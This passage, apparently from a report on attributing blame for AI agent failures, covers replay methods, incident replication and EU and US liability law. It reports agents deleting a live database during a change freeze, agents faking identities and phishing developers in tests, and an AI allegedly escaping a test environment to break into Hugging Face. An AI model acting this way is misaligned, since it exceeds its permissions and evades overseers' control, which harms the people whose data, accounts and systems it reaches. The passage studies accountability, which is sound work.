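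The last column shows how shared noise would help. If the agent looks up the order again but makes its later choices with the original random numbers, it decides on the refund every time, and the look-up's apparent effect disappears. This works in the example because nothing after the look-up changes. In practice, the new look-up may be worded differently or take an extra step, and then the old numbers no longer line up with the later choices.

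Some failures cause harm only if two separate steps both go wrong. Suppose each step has a 30% chance of going wrong again when the agent repeats it. Re-running the agent from the first step repeats both steps and lowers the harm rate from 100% to 9%. Re-running it from the second step keeps the first mistake and lowers the rate from 100% to 30%. These reductions of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, even though re-running both steps lowers the rate by only 91.

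Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which one could restore the original steps. With both mistakes redrawn, harm occurs 9% of the time. Restoring either mistake raises this to 30%, and restoring both raises it to 100%. Each mistake adds 21 points if it is restored first and 70 if it is restored second, an average of 45.5. In a test with these probabilities, the software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes, and about zero for a third step that didn't affect the outcome. These tests used small artificial models in which Shah had planted the cause, so they show that the arithmetic works, but not how well the method would work on a real agent.

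### Fixing a run with one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test explanations of a failed run by trying to repair it. They ask a language model to read the run, pick one step and propose a replacement action. They then restore the environment to the moment before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times on its own.

Some of those continuations would have succeeded without the correction, so Canale and Soulis also run a placebo in which they restore the same step, repeat the agent's original action, and let the agent continue five times. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo. When they chose steps at random and corrected nothing, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, so without a placebo even a worthless diagnosis would have looked useful.

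Agents work in a deterministic simulation of an online shop's office, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Before each test, the program repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the log byte for byte, which covers much of what a replay certificate requires.

In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer a defective email. Seven models replaced the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the placebo, a gain of 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. All five of its continuations failed, while three of five succeeded when the refund was left alone, for a score of −60. The placebo did better at the earlier step, probably because the agent then had to write the email again. The same effect made the harmless look-up seem important.

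Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models gained 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All 13 models were unable to repair the same five failures, possibly because those failures involved several independent mistakes.

A repair's success doesn't show that it fixed the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount can rescue the run, and both repairs score well, but only the first addresses why the agent went wrong.

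Hindsight also helps. In a second test, models watched the runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger diagnosers, gained 45.2 points when it read the failed runs afterwards but only 30.6 when it watched them live. So a model that can explain a failure afterwards might not have prevented it.

The study also leaves out the cases where a rate is least informative about a single run. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered after a restart, which excluded failures that came from one unlucky draw. A single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

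### Rebuilding an incident from a news report

Outside investigators often have no log. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports instead. Its system, ROGUE-AI, builds an offline copy of the situation a report describes and a matched control that lacks only the hazard identified in the report as the cause. It runs agents in both and compares how often harm occurs.

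In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a ban on changes. The report attributed the deletion to development work sharing a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues built one project whose tests use the live database and another whose tests use a temporary one. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions on the first project and in none of the 15 sessions on the second.

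They built 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way and ran five models on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. This is good evidence that such hazards make such harm more likely. But it shows the effect of changing a kind of situation, not what would have happened in the original run without the hazard. The agents in the replications usually ran a different model from the one involved in the incident.

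Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but this result is weaker than it sounds because a single harmful session is enough to count. In the main runs, none of the five models caused the harm in 51 of the 108 replications. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in 23 of these unchanged, and another 16 produced it after changes such as more turns or a missing product detail.

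A failed replication doesn't refute a report either. If none of 15 sessions causes harm, the true rate could still be about 20%. Reports also tend to leave out the conversation and tool results that led to the harmful step, so the rebuilt agent may face an easier choice than the original did.

For 208 harmful sessions, Wang and colleagues also looked for what caused the first harmful action. They cut each session just before that action and had the same model choose again, five times with the context unchanged and five times with each single edit. An edit counted as a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, the 95% intervals for the two rates didn't overlap, and a neutral note of the same length didn't reduce it as much. With only five choices per condition, the intervals don't overlap only if harm falls from five out of five to none, so this test must miss many weaker causes.

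At least one edit passed in 118 sessions. Most often, the harm disappeared when the researchers removed the task's request for the step or showed the agent the hazard. In 42 sessions, the model went ahead at least four times out of five and no edit helped, not even a warning just before the action. The researchers call another 14 sessions rare slips, in which the model usually chose something else when it tried again. The random numbers probably determined the outcome in those 14, and only a replay with the same random numbers could show whether a given edit would have changed it.

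The wording of a warning strongly affected how often the models caused harm. Wang and colleagues added a note after every tool result in the replications that each model failed most often, where harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. When the note named both the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. When the note stated only the fact, harm occurred in 58% to 82% of sessions.

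### From a rate to one run, and back

These methods answer different questions, and an investigator should choose the question first.

| Question | What to run | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would this run have gone differently with this edit? | Same-noise replay | Yes or no, if the old noise still fits |
| How often would agents in this position do it? | Resampling from the log | A rate |
| How often would agents get into this position? | New runs from the start | A rate |
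| Does this hazard make the harm more likely? | New runs with and without the hazard | A difference between rates |
| Would another action have rescued runs like this one? | Resampling after that action and after a placebo | A difference between rates |

A rate shows what one run would have done only if it is 0% or 100%, and the investigator has to be sure of it. This is hardest for rare events. The internal model stood down in 5.5% of resamples, and never when the company looked fictitious. But if an investigator sees no cases in 200 resamples, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. In that case, the chance that a run that stood down would also have done so if the company had looked fictitious could be as high as 27% (1.5 divided by 5.5). Similarly, if the model stands down in all 200 resamples, the true rate could be about 98.5%.

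For rates in between, every answer from none to all can remain possible. Neutral opening words raised the rate of standing down from 5.5% to 14%. Even if we knew both rates exactly, the runs that stand down with those words could include all of the runs that would have stood down without them, or none.

A same-noise replay has the opposite weakness. If the agent asks instead of deleting, the replay settles what it would have done in this run with this wording, but one success is compatible with almost any success rate. The run is also unrepresentative, because the investigator chose it for its bad outcome, so its noise is skewed towards that outcome.

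Replaying many incidents doesn't remove this bias. In the DELETE/ASK example, the strong warning would have turned about half of the past deletions into questions, but 70% of new runs with the warning end in a question. A company should use the first figure to say how many past deletions the warning would have prevented, and the second to predict how its agents will behave once it adds the warning.

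## Attributing harm when only the agent's side can be replayed

Someone who complains about an AI agent usually claims that the agent would have acted differently if somebody had done their job properly, and that the loss would then not have happened. Replay can sometimes settle the first claim, but the second usually depends on how people would have reacted.

### But-for causation and counterfactual harm

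Courts usually start from the but-for causation test, under which an act caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without the act. The probability of necessity is the chance that an act passes this test.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the test into an amount. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a placebo or following normal medical practice. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how well off it leaves the person. The harm is

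average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The average covers everything that might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Outcomes that would have left the person worse off count as zero in this average and are totaled separately as benefit. If someone lost €900 and would otherwise have lost either €900 or nothing, the harm is €900 times the probability of necessity.

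Two actions can have the same results on average but do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Recovery rates alone can't reveal this difference, just as experiments could not distinguish the two coin models.

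But-for causation gives odd results when a second cause would soon have produced the same outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so by the but-for test the heart attack did him no harm. An agent that deletes a database an hour before the disk fails would also escape blame. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by removing the heart attack while holding some facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman.

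They also replace the default action with a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and, in this wider sense of cause, caused a worse outcome instead of a better one. They object to default actions because a doctor who follows the guidelines may still give a patient a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm counts as zero. A developer could similarly argue that its agent harmed nobody because any standard agent would have done the same.

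Another of their examples involves a self-driving car that swerves into a fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing and says the car was justified. Bob compares the swerve with alerting him and says he could have steered around the stationary car. The definition makes clear that they disagree about which alternatives count, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Replaying the car's software couldn't settle it either, because a replay can't show how well Bob would have steered.

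| Part of a claim about harm | Can a replay settle it? |
|---|---|
| What the agent would have done in a specified alternative | Yes, with complete records and if the old noise still fits |
| What people and outside services would have done next | Only if someone can restore them |
| Which alternative to compare with | No, someone has to choose it |
| How well off the person was entitled to be | No, this is a legal or moral question |
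| How much the person lost | No, this needs evidence about the person |

### Would a warning have prevented the loss?

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to email customers about disrupted flights. An airline announces a delay, and the agent tells a customer that the flight will probably be cancelled. The customer gives up on the trip and loses €900, but the flight leaves that evening. The company had drafted a warning against predicting cancellations but never added it to the agent's prompt.

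In this situation, the agent sends such a message in 90% of runs without the warning and 20% of runs with it. Customers give up on a delayed trip 60% of the time if they get the message and 40% if they don't. How likely is it that the warning would have prevented this loss?

The calculation needs two assumptions. The warning can affect the customer only by changing what the agent does, which would be false if, for example, staff had also read the warning and phoned the customer. And the agent's random numbers must be unrelated to whatever determined how this customer would react, which is reasonable for an ordinary sampler. There are then three steps:

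1. Find the chance that the warning would have stopped the message. Out of 100 runs without the warning, 90 send the message and 10 don't. With the warning, 80 don't. At most 10 of those 80 would have stayed silent anyway, so the warning must stop at least 70 of the 90 messages, and it can stop at most 80. The chance is between 70/90 and 80/90, or 0.78 and 0.89.
2. Find the chance that the customer would have travelled without the message. The loss rates are 0.6 and 0.4, as they were for the server, so the bounds on the probability of necessity are again 0.33 and 1.
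3. Multiply the two. If the agent had sent the same email despite the warning, the customer would have read the same words and lost the same money. The warning prevents the loss only if the agent stays silent and the customer then travels.

The lowest possible answer is 0.78 × 0.33 = 0.26, and the highest is 0.89 × 1 = 0.89.

Now suppose the company kept the random numbers, and the investigator replays the run with the warning added. If the agent doesn't send the message, the chance in step 1 becomes 1, and only the uncertainty about the customer remains. If it sends the same message again, the chance becomes 0, and the customer's likely reaction no longer matters.

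| What the investigator knows | Chance that the warning would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| The rates only | 0.26 to 0.89 |
| The rates, and that the agent made a single two-way choice under a stable sampler rule | 0.26 to 0.78 |
| The replay with the warning doesn't send the message | 0.33 to 1 |
| The replay with the warning sends the same message | 0 |

A replay can therefore prove that the missing warning made no difference, but it can't prove on its own that the warning would have prevented the loss. The loss would have been prevented only if both the agent and the customer had behaved differently, so showing that either one wouldn't have defeats the claim. Showing that the agent would have behaved differently leaves the customer's side as uncertain as before. In this example, the replay that helps the customer's case raises the lower bound only from 0.26 to 0.33.

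To get further, the investigator needs evidence about the customer. If hotel records show that the customer had cancelled their room before the email arrived, they had probably given up already. If they replied that in that case they wouldn't go to the airport, the email probably made the difference.

The figure of exactly 0 applies only to the warning the company had drafted, and only if the agent sends the same message. A differently worded warning might have worked. If the agent instead writes in the replay that the flight "may" be cancelled, and 50% of customers give up after reading this, the chance that the warning would have prevented the loss is between 0.17 and 0.83, by the same formula. An investigator who recorded only that the agent "sent a message anyway" would then have wrongly cleared the company.

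### Effects that pass through later agents

The travel example has one agent and one reaction, but an action often affects several agents and people before any loss occurs. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's total effect on the outcome into a part that works through later agents' choices and a part that works through the environment. The agents can be people or programs. The method goes as follows:

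1. Take the outcome of the actual run.
2. Work out what every agent would have done later if the first action had been different. Make them do those things, but leave the first action as it was, and calculate the outcome. The difference from step 1 is the agents' part.
3. Change the first action as well, so that the environment also responds to it. The further difference is the environment's part.

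In the main example, a simulation of sepsis treatment, an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can overrule it. In one run, the treatment failed. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and chosen another treatment, the patient would have had an 82% chance of a good outcome. About 46% of that improvement would have come from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and about 54% from the direct effect on the patient. These two parts always add up to the total effect.

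Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this to apportion blame. The clinician could have been expected to know how the treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how the AI would respond, especially if it was a new version. They use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. Leaving out the AI's share, they assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

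They also tested the method on 8,728 alternative actions from failed runs. The simulated clinician's share of the effect fell as the clinician became more willing to trust the AI, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted its advice. This share makes sense as a measure of who was making the later decisions, but it is a more doubtful measure of blame, because a clinician who accepts everything without looking may be at fault for doing so.

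A second experiment has a similar problem. A language model gave instructions to two simulated robots delivering objects. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, and the language model responded by sending that robot to a different destination. The method assigned the agents' entire share of the effect to the robot and none to the language model, because only the robot's movements affected the score directly. An investigator who used these figures to attribute harm caused by a team of AI agents might assign none of it to the agent that gave the orders.

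The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a second agent issues a €200 voucher only because of the travel agent's message, and the customer can claim it only through a link in that message. The customer claims it. If we change the second agent's behaviour first, the company saves €200 and removing the link then saves nothing more, so the second agent is assigned the whole effect. If we remove the link first, the environment is assigned the whole effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues always change the agents first, but this order is a convention and doesn't show who was responsible.

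The calculations also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, and that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that more noise never moves the value down the order. This ordering gives a single answer where the data would allow many. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest using bounds instead.

For AI agents with complete logs, an investigator can replace the assumption about the agents with their actual sampler rules and recorded noise. But a later agent's choice may depend on the customer's reply, so replay alone can't determine what the agents would have done either.

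### Answering for a seed or for a rate

Suppose an agent sends a harmful message in one run out of 1,000, and customers start a million runs. About 1,000 people will receive the message, though for each of them, almost any other seed would have prevented it. Should the developer be held responsible for each harmful message, or for building an agent that sends them at that rate?

One argument for judging by the outcome is that the developer chose to sell a product that makes random choices, and earns money from the runs that go well. If an unlucky seed were an excuse, it would excuse all 1,000 cases, even though the developer could have predicted their number almost exactly. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), similarly says in its introductory notes that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour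 should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

The argument for judging developers by their agents' rate of harm is that a developer can control the weights, the prompt and the safeguards, but not which customer gets a harmful run. Two developers may take equal care and sell agents with the same rate of harm, yet only one has a serious accident. Blaming that developer more seems to punish bad luck. Judging by single runs can also make a dangerous agent look safe. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that agents did something unsanctioned in 10 of 122 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Someone who saw only one of the other 112 runs might have thought there was nothing to worry about.

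Responsibility for a rate may not lie with the developer alone. The institute said that its own design choices had partly enabled the incident, since it had turned on internet access and turned off the agents' safety classifiers. Some of the responsibility for the rate in its figures therefore lies with the institute, as the tester.

In a 2015 case described by Mondaq, the European Court of Justice held that a Boston Scientific pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective because its product group had a much higher failure rate than normal, without proof that the particular device was faulty. The revised directive's notes keep this principle for products from the same production series. It fits AI agents quite well because every copy of an agent has the same weights, so the defect may be that they all make bad choices too often, rather than a fault in one copy.

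For a developer with many customers, the two views conflict less than they seem to. If it pays €900 to each of the 1,000 victims, the bill is €900,000, and halving the rate would roughly halve that, so paying for outcomes gives it a reason to reduce the rate. The views diverge more for a small company that runs an agent a few times and has one accident. It seems fair to make that company compensate the victim, but one accident is weak evidence that it was careless. A fine, or an order to withdraw the agent, should depend on the rate and on what the company could have known about it.

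Replay complicates compensation because it covers the agent's choice but not the customer's response. Suppose the travel company's agent faces this situation 1,000 times without the warning. It sends 900 messages, and 540 of the customers who receive one give up on their trips. If the agent's choice is two-way and its sampler rule is stable, replays with the warning would show it staying silent in 420 of those 540 cases. A court that ordered compensation in all 420 might cover far more losses than the warning would have prevented. There are 580 losses without the warning, including 40 among the 100 customers who got no message, and there would be 440 with it. So the warning might have prevented only 140 losses.

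Nobody can identify those 140 customers from the rates and the replays. A court could award each of the 420 a third of their loss, and the total would be right if the warning prevented as few losses as possible. But customers whose trips the message ruined would get too little, and those who would have given up anyway would get something. Running more replays would not show whether this is fairer than awarding each customer all or nothing.

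### What a claimant has to prove

In American civil cases, a claimant usually has to show that their version of events is more likely than not. The rates alone don't show this for the travel customer, because the range from 0.26 to 0.89 includes figures below one half. Adding a replay in which the agent stays silent doesn't show it either, since the range is then 0.33 to 1. With different rates, the same replay could be enough to meet the standard. If only 25% of customers gave up without the message, the range would be 0.45 to 0.89 without the replay and 0.58 to 1 with it.

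National standards of proof in the European Union differ, and the directive leaves them in place. According to its notes, they often require a high degree of probability. The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier through disclosure rules and several presumptions.

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if customers use it over the internet, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. An agent on sale before that date can come under the rules later, because under the notes a substantial update counts as a new release.

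Many of the incidents that worry businesses fall outside the directive. It compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company whose agent deleted its customer database couldn't claim under it. A person could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, unless they could restore them at no cost. The travel customer probably couldn't, because purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. They would need another basis for a claim, such as their contract with the company.

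Where the directive does apply, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from existing evidence. It is less clear whether this would cover a replay, because running an old agent with a new prompt creates new evidence rather than compiling what the company already has. A claimant might do better to ask for the records and the means to run them.

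The table lists the presumptions in the European Union directive.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
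| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

The last presumption could matter most for AI agents. The notes give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and say a claimant shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works internally to show that proof is too difficult. The claimant needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely.

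The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and here replay favours companies. Suppose a court accepts that an agent was defective because it lacked a warning, and presumes that this defect caused the damage. The company can respond with a replay in which the agent does the same thing with the warning in place. The claimant has no equally strong reply, because even a replay in which the warning changes what the agent does leaves open what people would have done.

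A company could also try ten warnings and show the court only the ones that failed. The court should settle the wording before anyone runs the replay, or insist on seeing every attempt. If the company has the records but offers no replay, a judge might suspect that it ran one and disliked the result. Even if that suspicion is right, the travel customer still gets only the range of 0.33 to 1.

The directive also limits what a split between agents and environment can achieve. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Only the victim's own fault can reduce that amount, not a third party's contribution. The companies can then seek money from one another, and the shares that Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate might be useful there. A company can't escape liability merely by showing that the agent's behaviour was unexpected.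 It has to prove, for example, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

### Foreseeability and California's case against OpenAI

Some claims depend on what a company should have expected, and replaying one run gives little evidence of that. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over a July incident in which its AI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

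The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of agents escaping in the weeks before the attack, and that company officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If proven, these allegations would be better evidence of foreseeability than any replay, because OpenAI could have known before the attack how often its agents had escaped, but not which random numbers they would draw.

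According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have seen the attack coming.

The remedies also concern the company's general conduct. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from them and fine it $2,500 for each violation. To decide whether testing without certain safeguards was too risky, a court would need the rate of escapes with and without them. If OpenAI argued that a particular safeguard would not have stopped the July attack, replay could matter for the state's request that OpenAI return money people lost. The investigator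 would then need the records of the agents involved and of the systems they reached.

### Who holds the logs

The companies that run the model and deploy the agent hold most of the logs, and the victim usually has almost none. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and suggest limiting which customers can have agreements that no data will be stored, and keeping logs longer when agents handle money or can use people's accounts.

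Even a company that wants to cooperate may not have what an investigator needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that the text an attacker planted in an agent's context may disappear after the incident. It recommends collecting as much context as possible throughout the run, and recording changes to the agent's memory in a form that nobody can secretly alter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that deployers may be unable to monitor the context users provide. Detailed logs also threaten privacy, because attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names.

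The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and companies will generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

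An ordinary coding or customer-service agent may never count as high-risk. The Act's logging rules are also meant to help companies spot risks and monitor how a system is working. Those purposes don't clearly require companies to keep sampling seeds, so a company could comply fully and still be unable to replay a run.

The delay also weakens the new liability rules. Under the directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties won't apply for nearly a year after the directive takes effect, so until then claimants will have to rely on a logging requirement in some other law.

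Missing logs don't automatically count as a refusal to disclose. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a company that never recorded a seed has no seed to hand over. The claimant could still argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a causal link is likely. California's complaint describes a different problem, in which the company allegedly has the information and won't share it. Smalley reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

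Whether a company benefits from keeping its seeds depends on what else the claimant can prove. In the original travel example, keeping them can hardly hurt the company if the court looks only at the rates and the replay. Either the replay clears the company, or the lower bound rises to 0.33, still below one half. But if only 25% of customers would have given up without the message, the same replay could raise the lower bound from 0.45 to 0.58 and make the company lose the case. So companies have the least reason to keep seeds voluntarily when the other evidence against them is strong, which is when a legal duty to keep them would matter most.
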